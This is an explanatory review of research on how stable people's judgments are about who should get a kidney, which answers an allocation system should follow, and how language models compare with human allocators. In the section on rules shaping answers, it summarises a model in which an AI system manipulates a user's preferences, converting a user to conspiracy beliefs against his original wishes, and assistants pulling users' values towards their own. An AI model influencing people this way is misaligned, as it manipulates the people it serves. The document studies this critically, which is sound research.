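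Among the real participants, model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text calls this correlation positive, but the sign is negative and the researchers interpret it as a decline.) The relationship is weak, with the time gap accounting for less than 2% of the variation in how the pairs of sessions rank on stability. It is statistically significant, but each person who completed all five sessions contributed ten pairs of sessions, and those pairs are not independent. People had also usually completed other sessions during the longer gaps, so the decline could be due to practice with the task rather than the passing of time.

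The sessions were also close together, about 45 hours apart on average, and even the people who completed all five finished in a little over eight days. A faint trend over eight days is not enough to predict how answers would change over the years an allocation rule might be in use. The trend might level off after a week, or small changes might add up.

Some disagreement between models would appear even if people never changed, because 60 answers are not enough to determine someone's priorities exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by creating an artificial respondent with fixed rules. In the second study, this respondent always chose the patient who had waited longer. If the patients were tied on that, it chose the one with more elderly dependants, and so on down a list of five features. The researchers then compared models of its sessions in the same way as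 models of real people's sessions. These are simple percentages of agreement, with no correction for chance:

| Models compared (second study) | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Artificial respondent, different sessions | 88.6% |
| Same real person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different real people | 73.4% |

Agreement was about 11 points short of 100% even for an artificial respondent who was perfectly consistent. For real people it was about 9 points lower still, and this difference is the evidence that their priorities changed. The difference may overstate the change, because a consistent person with a subtler rule than the artificial respondent's would be harder to model from 60 answers.

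The most surprising result is that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with other people. The real gap is probably wider than the table suggests, because the researchers compared different people using models trained on all of each person's sessions, but compared each person with themselves using models trained on one session each, which contain more error. The size of the gap matters to a hospital deciding whether to learn what a particular surgeon thinks. If it were only six points, the hospital would gain little, because the surgeon's opinion next week would resemble a colleague's almost as much as the surgeon's own opinion today.

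### A week later, with other moral questions

The same is true outside kidney allocation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 as a neutral midpoint. Six to eight days later, they rated the dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

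The analysis covered 288 people. On average, 49% changed their rating of a dilemma when asked again. 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other, and another 11% moved on to the midpoint or off it. Crossing rates ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma. The average crossing covered 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, so these were more than small movements around the middle.

The 14% for sacrificial dilemmas compares answers from two occasions, so it is comparable to the kidney studies' estimate of 20% for the pair in the table, not to their 14% of answers that departed from a person's usual choice. The remaining difference may arise because people torn between two kidney patients had to pick one, while people torn over a sacrificial dilemma could choose the midpoint.

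In a third round, another week later, people who had changed sides once were more likely than others to change sides again. This suggests that most of them were wavering and had not settled on a new opinion after the first round, though that alone does not determine which of their answers a system should follow.

The instability was also spread across many participants. Between the first two rounds, 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint on any of the six dilemmas, and most of the others crossed it on only one or two. So a typical person has fairly steady moral views, with an occasional reversal that is hard to predict.

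### Months and years

An allocation rule can stay in use for a decade, so asking people again after a week or two is a short test. In *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024) write about the "shelf life" of preference estimates and argue that policymakers can use them only if they still hold after collection. Researchers have tested this for several kinds of health priority, but not for organ allocation.

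*Stability of Stated Preferences* (Luyten and Kessels, 2023) reports the most informative test, which happened to span the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2019, the researchers asked people in Flanders, in northern Belgium, to make ten choices between vaccination programmes competing for public money. They repeated the survey in April 2020, during Belgium's first lockdown. The paper describes the gap as six months, although the dates are four months apart. In all, 612 people gave usable answers both times.

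The order of priorities stayed mostly the same. Wiping out a disease and being certain that the vaccine works were the most important considerations in both surveys, and avoiding the costs of treatment and lost work did not matter in either. The number of deaths a vaccine would prevent mattered less during the lockdown than before. Luyten and Kessels call the changes relatively small, given how extreme the circumstances were.

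Whether the changes are small depends on how one plans to use the answers. Among the 612 people who answered twice, the estimated weight on preventable deaths fell by about 40% relative to the weight on wiping out the disease. A committee that wanted a general sense of public priorities could accept that. In a points formula, however, a change of that size could easily reverse a decision between two programmes or two patients.

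Evidence over longer periods covers broader questions. In *How Stable Are Individual Preferences for Health Expenditure in Germany?* (Vogt and Uphaus, 2025), participants in two surveys, in April 2019 and April 2023, divided an imaginary budget of €100 billion among groups of diseases. The preferred divisions were fairly similar, despite the pandemic in between. Each survey had only about 160 participants, mostly young, well-educated acquaintances of the students who recruited them. The samples were also separate, so they can't show whether any individual's view changed. In Spain, *Public Healthcare* (Prieto-Herraez, González-Arteaga and de Andrés Calle, 2020) found that preferences about public healthcare in a regular national survey were very stable from 1995 to 2018.

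Studies of stability can also leave out the people whose answers were most likely to change. *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Vo, Woode and Chen, asked members of the Australian public twice, six months apart, which of 20 considerations mattered most in the use of AI in healthcare. Avoiding harm, accuracy and privacy came top both times, and the researchers report good reliability. But they analysed only the 316 people who said that their attitude to AI had not changed. That is a reasonable way to test whether a questionnaire gives consistent readings, but it can't show how long the public's priorities last.

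None of these studies went back to the same people after several years to ask which of two patients should be treated first. The German and Spanish results make it plausible that a population's broad priorities last for years, but they don't show that the exact trade-off between waiting time and survival stays the same. The Flemish result is a reason to doubt that it does.

### Do the changes cancel out?

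A national rule would use the answers of hundreds or thousands of people, so some of the individual inconsistency should average out. *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States* provides direct evidence of this. Participants chose between descriptions of different states of ill health, then repeated the task four to six weeks later. The 300 German participants gave the same answer 80.2% of the time, and the 305 French participants 70.6%. Yet the researchers' estimates of how people valued each state stayed close, on a scale where full health counts as 1 and death as 0. The average difference was 0.08 in Germany and 0.05 in France, even though the French participants were less consistent.

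Averaging preserves the order of priorities better than their size. Suppose 80 people in 100 favour Patient A and 20 favour Patient B, and everyone goes against their own view 15% of the time. A survey would record about 71 choices for A (85% of 80, plus 15% of 20). The majority would still favour A, but the odds would fall from 4:1 to about 2.4:1. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers would put the two patients' scores too close together, which matters most in a system that adds up points.

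A survey can even rank two options in the wrong order if people on one side change their answers more often than people on the other. Suppose 55 people favour A but choose it only 80% of the time, while 45 favour B and choose it 95% of the time. The survey would record about 46 choices for A and 54 for B, putting B ahead even though more people favour A.

A few changed answers can reverse a close result. In Freedman's survey, 151 people chose the young heavy drinker with cancer and 138 chose the healthy 70-year-old, so seven people changing sides would have reversed the majority. If one respondent in five would have answered differently on another day, as for the hard pair in the table above, about 58 of the 289 would have changed their answer. Most of these changes would offset one another, but a net shift of seven or eight people would be ordinary, and the chance of a reversal is roughly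 one in five. Boerstler and colleagues give a similar warning about the 52.9% who chose Patient A in their survey.

Averaging also works only when people change independently. The lockdown in Flanders affected everyone at once, and a larger sample would have measured the shift more precisely without removing it. Software that learns from a single surgeon cannot average over many people. The surgeon would have to answer the same hard questions on several days before anyone could tell a settled view from a passing one.

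## When answers change, which ones should the system follow?

If the surgeon's answers differ from day to day, the designer still has to choose one set of weights for the software, and the sensible choice depends on why the answers changed. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from arbitrary ones, which it should ignore. A change is legitimate when the person has learned a relevant fact, thought of a new reason or worked out a view through practice. It is arbitrary when its cause has no bearing on who should get a kidney, such as tiredness, wandering attention or the order of the questions.

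This is hard to apply because a survey records choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose a respondent favours the patient who has waited longer on Monday, and the patient with more years to gain on Thursday. The survey would record the same two answers whether the respondent had decided in between that saving years of life matters more than a fair queue, or was distracted on Thursday.

Even order effects are not always arbitrary. Someone who has just read about a patient with four children may notice for the first time that dependants matter, and apply the thought to the next pair. That person has learned something, unlike someone who tends to pick whichever patient is on the left. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that the order and wording of moral puzzles swayed professional philosophers as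 much as other academics. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) argues against distrusting moral judgments on this basis, because a principle strict enough to discredit them would also discredit memory, testimony and careful reasoning.

### Four groups of respondents

Keswani and colleagues looked for the causes of change in the pattern of the answers. They split their 404 participants at the median twice, once by how steadily people answered the six repeated pairs and once by how well the models of their successive sessions agreed. For each session they also estimated what share of a person's decision-making each of the eight patient features accounted for. They combined the shares into a measure of complexity called entropy:

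complexity = −(share 1 × ln share 1 + share 2 × ln share 2 + …)

Someone who decides by one feature alone scores 0. Someone who relies equally on all eight scores about 2.08, the maximum.

| Repeated answers | Models of each session | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Started with simple methods and relied increasingly on their top feature |
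| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Started with more complex methods, then moved weight from their second feature to their top one |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in method |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Used the most features, and kept changing the weights |

These groups are less precise than they look in the table. A split at the median labels about half of any sample unsteady, however steady everyone is. In addition, the published formula for the steadiness of a person's models adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted it, someone who missed two sessions would score lower for that reason alone.

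The trends vary in strength too. The drift towards simpler methods was weak, with session number accounting for about 5% of the variation in complexity among the 147 people and about 4% among the 49. Among the 153, session number correlated much more strongly, at 0.74, with how much people's weights had changed, but the researchers measured change as a running total, which can only go up. How high the total rose is more informative, though some of the rise comes from error in estimating eight weights from 60 answers.

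The 55 people with steady methods and unsteady answers are the easiest to understand. When a person weighs many features, the considerations on each side often nearly balance, so a small shift in judgment can change the choice. Across the whole sample, people who used more features changed their answers more often, even after the researchers allowed for how close each pair was. People who took longer to answer were also slightly less steady. So an unsteady answer isn't necessarily careless. The 153 did answer faster than the 55, which may mean that they thought less. But Keswani and colleagues also suggest that they may have treated each case on its own merits without trying to be consistent.

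How the system should treat the two unsteady groups depends on why their answers change. If these people have not yet formed a view, Keswani and colleagues would show them more cases and wait for the view to settle. If they think through each case from scratch because a life is at stake, the system could follow their current answers and point out the inconsistencies to them.

### Tired, or clearer about what matters?

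The same ambiguity affects the 196 people who came to rely more on one feature, and here the two explanations call for opposite responses.

One explanation is fatigue. Each session took about 22 minutes, and people could save a lot of effort by looking mainly at one feature, such as years of life, and skimming the others. If fatigue explains the change, the early sessions are the better guide, because people were still considering everything they thought relevant.

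The other explanation is that people often work out what they prefer while choosing, rather than consulting a ranking they already hold. Psychologists call this preference construction. Someone new to kidney allocation may start by giving every feature some weight and discover after a hundred cases that one of them nearly always determines their choice. In that case, the later sessions are the better guide.

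Data of this kind could be used to check whether people simplified their method because they were tired or because they were forming a view. Sessions were about two days apart, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off between them, though boredom with the survey might not have. If tiredness were the cause, people would simplify during a session and recover by the start of the next, whereas people who were forming a view should keep using the simpler method.

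People who finished all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them. In the two groups that became simpler, these scores differed most from the weights inferred from their choices, probably because people named more features as important than they used. That fits the fatigue explanation a little better. But the difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings of the features instead of scores. The mismatch also need not come from fatigue, since a person can believe that many things matter in principle and that one of them decides most cases.

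Interviews can reveal more than surveys about why people's answers change. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public, asking them to explain their kidney decisions aloud, and four changed their minds during the explanation about whether a feature should count. Two of them changed their view of dependants. Another had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, then used them in a hard comparison as a sign of quality of life. A survey would have recorded only that this person had begun to give weight to working hours. From the explanation, a designer can learn that the person cares about quality of life, which working hours measure badly.

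An explanation does not prove that a change is legitimate, because people can find reasons for a judgment that something else caused. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers two versions of a case in which killing one person saves five, then asked whether they endorsed a moral principle often used to tell such cases apart. Of those who saw the cases in one order, 62% endorsed the principle, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other. Many of them could presumably have defended their answer well.

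### One respondent, five targets

The choice of target can determine which of the two patients in the earlier example gets priority. Patient A would probably live longer with the kidney, but Patient B has waited longer. B gets priority if a year of waiting counts for more than 2.5 predicted years of life.

Imagine a respondent called Dana who takes part in five sessions. In the models fitted to Dana's answers, a year of waiting is worth 4 predicted years of life in the first session, then 3, 3, 2 and 1. Like the 196 people above, Dana relies more and more on one feature, predicted years of life. An interviewer then asks Dana why waiting matters. Dana realises that part of the reason was a belief that people who have waited a long time will die soon, which the system would count separately as urgency. Dana sets that part aside and settles on 2 years.

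| Target | Predicted years that a year of waiting is worth | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4 | B |
| Latest answer | 1 | A |
| Average of the five sessions | 2.6 | B |
| Answer after reflection | 2 | A |
| Rule that records uncertainty | Anywhere from 1 to 4 | Undecided |

Following the *first answer* assumes that Dana had a settled view from the start. Boredom and long exposure to the survey can't have affected that answer, but people need time to get used to the task. Chan, Doyle and colleagues found in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that people in pilot tests for another kidney survey decided much faster after the first three pairs, which suggests that they had still been learning what to do. This rule also takes no account of what happens to Dana afterwards. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), cite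 the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform a person's values. Starting dialysis could easily be one of them.

The *latest answer* has the advantage of being Dana's current opinion. If Dana asked the researchers to replace an old answer with a new one, they would need a good reason to refuse. Using the latest answer without such a request assumes that it is the best informed. If Dana was just bored by the fifth session, the system would give the kidney to A because of that boredom. Some training methods give recent choices extra weight without discarding the old ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that these methods suit legitimate change, whereas methods built to resist noise suit random error. Somebody therefore has to work out why the answers changed before choosing a method.

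An *average* assumes that Dana held one view all along and that the answers scatter around it, but a steady fall from 4 to 1 doesn't look much like scatter. The result can also depend on how the trade is expressed. The researchers could just as reasonably average the years of waiting that Dana would trade for one predicted year of life. Those five figures are 0.25, 0.33, 0.33, 0.5 and 1, and their average is 0.48. A year of waiting is then worth about 2.1 predicted years, which reverses the result and gives the kidney to A.

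Tomašev and colleagues describe a philosophical case for a kind of average, Richard Pettigrew's view that a person whose values change should decide by weighing the values of their past, present and expected future selves. That is plausible for a choice about one's own life, such as whether to have children, because all those selves have a stake in it. It is much less plausible here, because Dana's earlier self has no stake in which stranger gets a kidney. If Dana now thinks the earlier view was a mistake, it is hard to see why it should still count.

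Following the *answer after reflection* assumes that thinking improves judgment. In Dana's case it clearly did, by removing a consideration that the system would otherwise have counted twice. It doesn't always help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some of the philosophers in their study pause and consider other ways of describing the case, and the effects of order and framing were no smaller. The required pause was only about 15 seconds, so this is little evidence about the effect of an hour of discussion. In a longer discussion, an interviewer who asks about fairness may lead Dana to a different answer from one who asks about survival. Reflection deserves the most trust when the researchers can identify what it corrected, as they can with Dana's double counting.

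A *rule that records uncertainty* would store the whole range from 1 to 4. It could still decide many cases. If one patient would live ten years longer and the other had waited only one year longer, all five of Dana's sessions would favour the first. But it couldn't choose between A and B, and because someone has to get the kidney, the designers need a second rule for such cases. They might let a committee decide or use a lottery, perhaps giving B a 60% chance because three of the five sessions favoured B. The designers also couldn't tell from the range whether a respondent was torn or careless.

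When nobody knows why the answers changed, recording the uncertainty still seems the best of the five targets. It limits the harm of a wrong guess to cases where Dana's answers conflict, while the other four require treating the guess as a fact. When researchers know the cause, they should use that knowledge, and the system has the most reason to follow the answer given after reflection if it corrected an identifiable mistake.

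Pooling many respondents would not help if most of them drifted towards predicted years of life, as Dana did. A survey with five sessions would then give older patients lower priority than a survey with one would, so the number of sessions would partly determine who gets a kidney. But people's top features differed in Keswani and colleagues' data, so some of the drift would cancel out.

### When the rule shapes the answers

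Dana's answers changed without influence from the allocation system, but a system in use for years may help form the values people later use to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In this model, each action by an AI system can change the person as well as the world, and the changed person may score the same action differently.

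In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then scores each further exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert Bob, against Bob's original wishes.

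Using Bob's initial values would prevent this, but only if Bob starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers ask, the system will keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They warn that asking again may not fix it, because Bob may ask the system to continue as before.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets, including the person's initial values, their final values and a "privileged" set that somebody has judged to be correct. All eight have flaws. Some encourage influence that people would not want, and others are so cautious that the system can hardly act. They also show that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. For instance, if a tutor gets a reluctant pupil to love reading, the pupil's scores could match Bob's. We may therefore be unable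 to tell from the numbers alone whether a change was legitimate.

Part of this worry does not apply to kidney allocation today. Nobody trains matching software to maximise public approval, so it has no incentive to persuade anyone. But lock-in can happen without such an incentive. Doctors and patients who have lived for a decade with Britain's seven-year rule may come to think of seven years as the natural limit on waiting, and say so when a committee consults them.

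Direct evidence that a system's output can change people's judgments about who should get a kidney is weak. Chan and colleagues told participants that an AI had assessed their values, but the assessments were random. Participants then chose between patients with a longer life expectancy and patients with more dependants.

- In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, received an assessment and faced the same ten choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect.
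- In the second, with 322 people, the assessment came before any choices. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% for people who received no assessment, a difference just short of statistical significance. Telling people that they cared more about dependants had no clear effect.
- In the third, with 369 people, an assessment credited to "expert psychologists" raised choices for the longer-lived patient from 40% to 60%. The same assessment credited to an AI raised them only to 45%, which could easily be chance.

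People may be harder to influence once they have practised making a decision. But the first study also used simpler comparisons and different wording, so practice may not explain the difference. All three studies tested only a single remark about the participant, which is very different from living under a national rule for years.

Tomašev and colleagues simulated longer exposure, using personal AI assistants. In their model, circumstances change at a steady rate and people's values need to change with them. The assistant learns the user's values with a delay and pulls the user back towards what it has learned. In the long run, the delays measured in time steps are

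user's delay behind circumstances = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

assistant's delay behind the user = 1 / λ

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates, and w is how fast the user learns from circumstances. With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, a user with no assistant is 20 steps behind circumstances. A pull of 0.1 increases that lag to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.5 increases it to 120. The assistant stays 10 steps behind the user in both cases, so an auditor who checked only whether the assistant matched its user would see no difference between them, even though the stronger pull leaves the user three times as far out of date.

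The model assumes that each set of circumstances has a correct set of values, which many people would deny in the case of kidney allocation. Most people also encounter a national rule far less than a personal assistant. But the same problem could affect an allocation system. If the current rule had helped to shape public opinion, a survey showing that the public agrees with the rule would be weak evidence that it is right.

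Faster updating helps in this model. With a pull of 0.1, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the user's delay from 40 steps to 24. This seems to conflict with Carroll and colleagues' warning about asking again, but the models differ because Tomašev's users keep learning from the world around them, whereas the locked-in Bob does not. Asking again is therefore more likely to correct a rule if respondents draw their opinions from something besides the rule itself, such as experience of dialysis or knowledge of how other countries allocate kidneys.

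Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is to accept a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In kidney allocation, the closest equivalent to doing nothing is keeping the existing rule. If that rule gives the kidney to B, the Dana of the first three sessions would veto a change, and if it gives the kidney to A, the Dana of the last two sessions would. The existing rule therefore stays in place in both cases, regardless of how it came about.

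Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also consider this test too conservative. They argue that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable, since even asking a question helps to form the answer, and that designers should set limits on it. One of their limits is reflective endorsement, which means that the person should not regret how things went when looking back at the end. They sketch the mathematics but have no direct way to measure the preferences involved. A more basic difficulty is that the system has influenced the person who is looking back. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including one on manipulation, and these have to provide most of the protection in a case like Bob's.

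People's contentment can be misleading even when nobody has manipulated them. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has come to want less because more was out of reach, like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes preferences in this way, including how far people stand up for themselves. Suppose a 72-year-old on dialysis says that younger patients should come first. The patient may sincerely believe it, or may have stopped hoping for a kidney after years under a rule that favours the young. In either case, the answer could be stable and survive long reflection.

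Discounting the answer on that basis would be patronising, because many older people have good reasons for holding this view. A better check is to ask whether the patient would still give the same answer if the rule gave older people a realistic chance, and to compare the answer with those of patients of the same age in a country where the rule does give them that chance.

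## How well do AI models reproduce people's allocation judgments?

After designers choose which of a person's answers to follow, the software must still predict how that person would choose between patients not described in the survey. It does this fairly well for people who answer consistently and much less well for people who don't. Large language models, which doctors and patients already consult for advice, agree with most people about easy cases. On hard cases, they often differ from the majority and tend to give a single answer when people disagree.

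### How people say they decide

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, asking them to choose between the patients in three pairs and explain each choice. Half of the participants applied a cut-off to a patient's feature, or adjusted it in some other way, before weighing it. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Three cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. The interviewers had mentioned that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range.

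How much a feature mattered could also depend on the other features. One participant looked first at years of life, and at dependants only if the years were close. Two thought children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in the next because the first two patients were more alike in everything else.

When a choice was hard, eight participants decided by a single feature and four gave each patient points. The interviewers then described five ways of deciding, and many participants thought weighting the features came closest to what they did. But they could only say which features weighed more, and building a points system requires knowing how much more.

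### What a weighted sum cannot express

Most models in this field use a weighted sum, as the US lung score does. Imagine a respondent called Sam who, like three of the people interviewed, cares whether a patient has children but not how many. Sam makes two choices:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Sam picks | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 child, 10 years gained | No children, 15 years gained | A | A child counts for more than 5 years |
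| Second choice | 2 children, 10 years gained | 1 child, 11 years gained | B | A child counts for less than 1 year |

A weighted sum adds the same amount for every child, so no weight can reproduce both choices. A compromise weight of three years per child gets both wrong, with totals of 13 to 15 in the first choice and 16 to 14 in the second.

A designer who knows about this problem can easily fix it. Replacing the number of children with a yes-or-no item for having any lets a weighted sum fit Sam's judgments perfectly. But the same change would misrepresent a respondent who gives weight to each additional child, so the designer has to decide for each person whether to make it.

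Ignoring small differences causes a deeper problem because it can make choices circular. Suppose "close" means within five years for the participant who looked at years of life first and at dependants only if the years were close. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, B would gain 16 and has one child, and C would gain 12 and has two. The participant would choose B over A and C over B, because the years are close in each pair and the chosen patient has more children. But the participant would choose A over C, because a difference of eight years is not close.

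No scoring formula, however complicated, can reproduce these three choices, because scores put the patients in a single order and the choices run in a circle. An allocation system can't follow them either, since only one patient can be first in line. The sensible response is to show the respondent the circle and ask which choice to give up.

Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with points, so that a formula decides cases the rules don't settle. Britain's kidney policy already works this way, with a cut-off at seven years of waiting and points for patients who have waited less. A neural network could learn many of these patterns without anyone writing them down, but it would be hard to tell a patient why the network had put someone else first.

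### Predicting one person's answers

In their study of repeated sessions, Keswani and colleagues tested three kinds of model on the 404 people who had completed at least three:

- **A scoring network.** A small neural network gives each patient a score and picks the higher one. The researchers trained a separate network for each respondent.
- **A direct network.** This also learns from one respondent, but it predicts the choice without scoring the patients.
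- **A fine-tuned language model.** The researchers took GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it further on half of everyone's answers, pooled together.

Each network learned from 80% of a person's answers and predicted the rest. Among the four groups described earlier, the scoring network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The direct network had a similar gap. The language model's gap was only 5 points, but this was not an advantage, because it made more errors than the networks in every group, including the steadiest.

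The set-up explains much of the language model's poor result. Its input described the differences between the two patients and nothing about the respondent, so it had to make the same prediction for every respondent. It also couldn't have learned Sam's rule, because the input represented one child against none and two against one as the same difference.

The 16-point gap overstates how poorly the networks did, for two reasons. If someone goes against their usual answer to a question one time in five, no model can predict more than about 80% of their answers to it. The researchers also formed the groups partly by checking how well a model of one session's answers agreed with a model of the next. People whose answers are hard to model will often fail that check, so the grouping method itself created some of the gap.

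### Does a fitted model go out of date?

Keswani and colleagues tested whether the models became less accurate over time. They trained the scoring network on one session and tested it on later ones, repeating this for each of the first four sessions. In the least steady group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, and the result of the fourth fell just short of statistical significance.

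Error rose modestly over time for networks trained on the first session. The researchers' fitted curve implies that it went from about 27% ten questions after training to about 31% after 230 questions in the least steady group, and from about 15% to 17% in the steadiest group. This is the most direct evidence in kidney allocation that a fixed model of someone's judgments becomes less accurate as their answers change.

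The evidence also covers little more than a week, and some of the detailed results don't fit the main finding neatly. Networks trained on the fourth session had only the fifth left to predict, so the rise in error in that test happened within a single session. That looks more like tiredness than a change in values. For networks trained on the second session, error rose faster in the steadiest group than in the least steady one.

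The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the results as well. The researchers measured error over batches of ten consecutive questions, and the first-session analysis has 28,219 observations. Even if all 404 people had completed every session, they could have supplied only 9,696 separate batches, so the batches must have overlapped, with the same answers counted several times. The researchers also chose a curve that flattens over time, so a health service can't use it to predict how far a rule would drift in five years.

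### When people would rather toss a coin

All these models have to pick a patient, as did the people whose answers they were trained on. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people can decline to choose. They gave two groups 15 choices about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient. The other group, of 62, could also flip a coin, and did so in 30% of answers.

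Researchers often assume that a coin flip means the patients seem equally deserving. If so, people who would have flipped a coin should split evenly when forced to choose. Another assumption is that researchers can drop the coin flips without changing the balance of the other votes. The results fit neither:

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Less popular patient's share |
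|---|---|---|---|
| Group that had to choose | 751 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Group with a coin, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 11.3% |
| Group with a coin, flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 22.7% |

If the two groups had similar views, forcing a choice would have turned about 71% of the coin flips into votes for the more popular patient. Many people who flipped a coin therefore seem to have leaned toward one patient, but not strongly enough to want to decide a stranger's fate.

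A survey that forces people to choose can make a slight preference look like a strong conviction. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. Bradley-Terry scores from the forced answers would be far apart, although most respondents would have preferred to treat the two patients alike.

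The researchers then tried to work out why people flip coins. In a larger survey, two groups of 132 people each made 40 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and dependants, again with a coin for only one group. The simplest explanation they tested is that people flip when the gap between the patients is too small. If u(i) and u(j) are the values a respondent places on patients i and j, and λ is a threshold, the three possible answers get these scores:

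- choose i: u(i) − u(j)
- choose j: u(j) − u(i)
- flip a coin: λ

The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the three scores. If λ is 1 and the gap is 0.5 in i's favour, the respondent chooses to flip a coin 55% of the time, picks i 33% of the time and picks j 12% of the time. If the gap widens to 2, the respondent picks i 72% of the time and chooses to flip a coin 27% of the time.

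This explanation was the best fit for only 29 of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once. For 22 others, the best fit was a model in which people flip when both patients seem highly deserving. For another 30, it was a neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip. The researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person, so these classifications are rough, but no single explanation fit everyone best. A designer who allows coin flips in a survey would also have to ask what people mean by them.

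### Language models as allocators

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put questions from these human studies to nine language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since superseded all nine.

On 14 pairs from McElfresh and colleagues' work, the models generally matched the human majority in prioritising younger patients and lighter drinkers, but diverged from it on dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models matched the majority when dependants were the only difference, but not when age or drinking also differed.

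The answers about dependants were also unstable. Changing the order of the questions, listing the patients the other way round or removing the memory of earlier answers could reverse a model's choice, almost always in pairs where dependants differed. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Several models reversed their answers to the same two pairs both when it was lowered and when it was raised. Randomness alone can't easily explain that, and those runs may have listed the patients in a different order.

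Dickerson and colleagues tested models on Freedman's 28 pairs of patient profiles. Every model matched the 289 human respondents on the top two and bottom two profiles, but many gave more weight to drinking than to age, whereas people gave more weight to age. Two of the Gemini models matched the human order exactly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health.

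Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, which Dickerson and colleagues count as a departure from human judgment. Whether it is one depends on how the human answers are counted. In the head-to-head comparisons described earlier, a majority of people also favored every 30-year-old over every 70-year-old. But the models did not reproduce how divided people were, with 48% disagreeing with the majority in one pairing.

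That was true of the other models too. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the human majority. When the researchers put each pair to a model 60 times, between 0.2% and 6.2% of its answers went against its usual choice. One objection is that this compares a crowd with a single respondent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would probably use one model for many patients, so patients would face that model's range of answers. This reply is reasonable, but a model that answered at random in the same proportions as people would treat identical patients differently. Reporting that 48% of people disagreed therefore seems a better way to represent them than siding with them 48% of the time.

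The models matched people's judgments no better when the researchers let them flip a coin to decide between two patients. They rarely chose the coin flip, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less than people. Rewording the option as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

On pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' study, the models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the stronger candidate. On divisive pairs, most models often disagreed with the human majority. They gave more weight than people did to years of life and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. The human majority on such pairs can be very small, so disagreeing with it is weak evidence of a fault, and the consistent difference in weights is stronger evidence.

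### What further training can repair

Dickerson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning language models to match people's judgments more closely. They trained four small or medium-sized open models on the first 30 answers from each of 132 people, then tested whether the models could predict the last ten.

| Test | Before training | After training | Simple decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 54–58% correct | 69–77% correct | 78% correct |
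| Two options and a coin | 41–46% correct | 56–66% correct | 64% correct |

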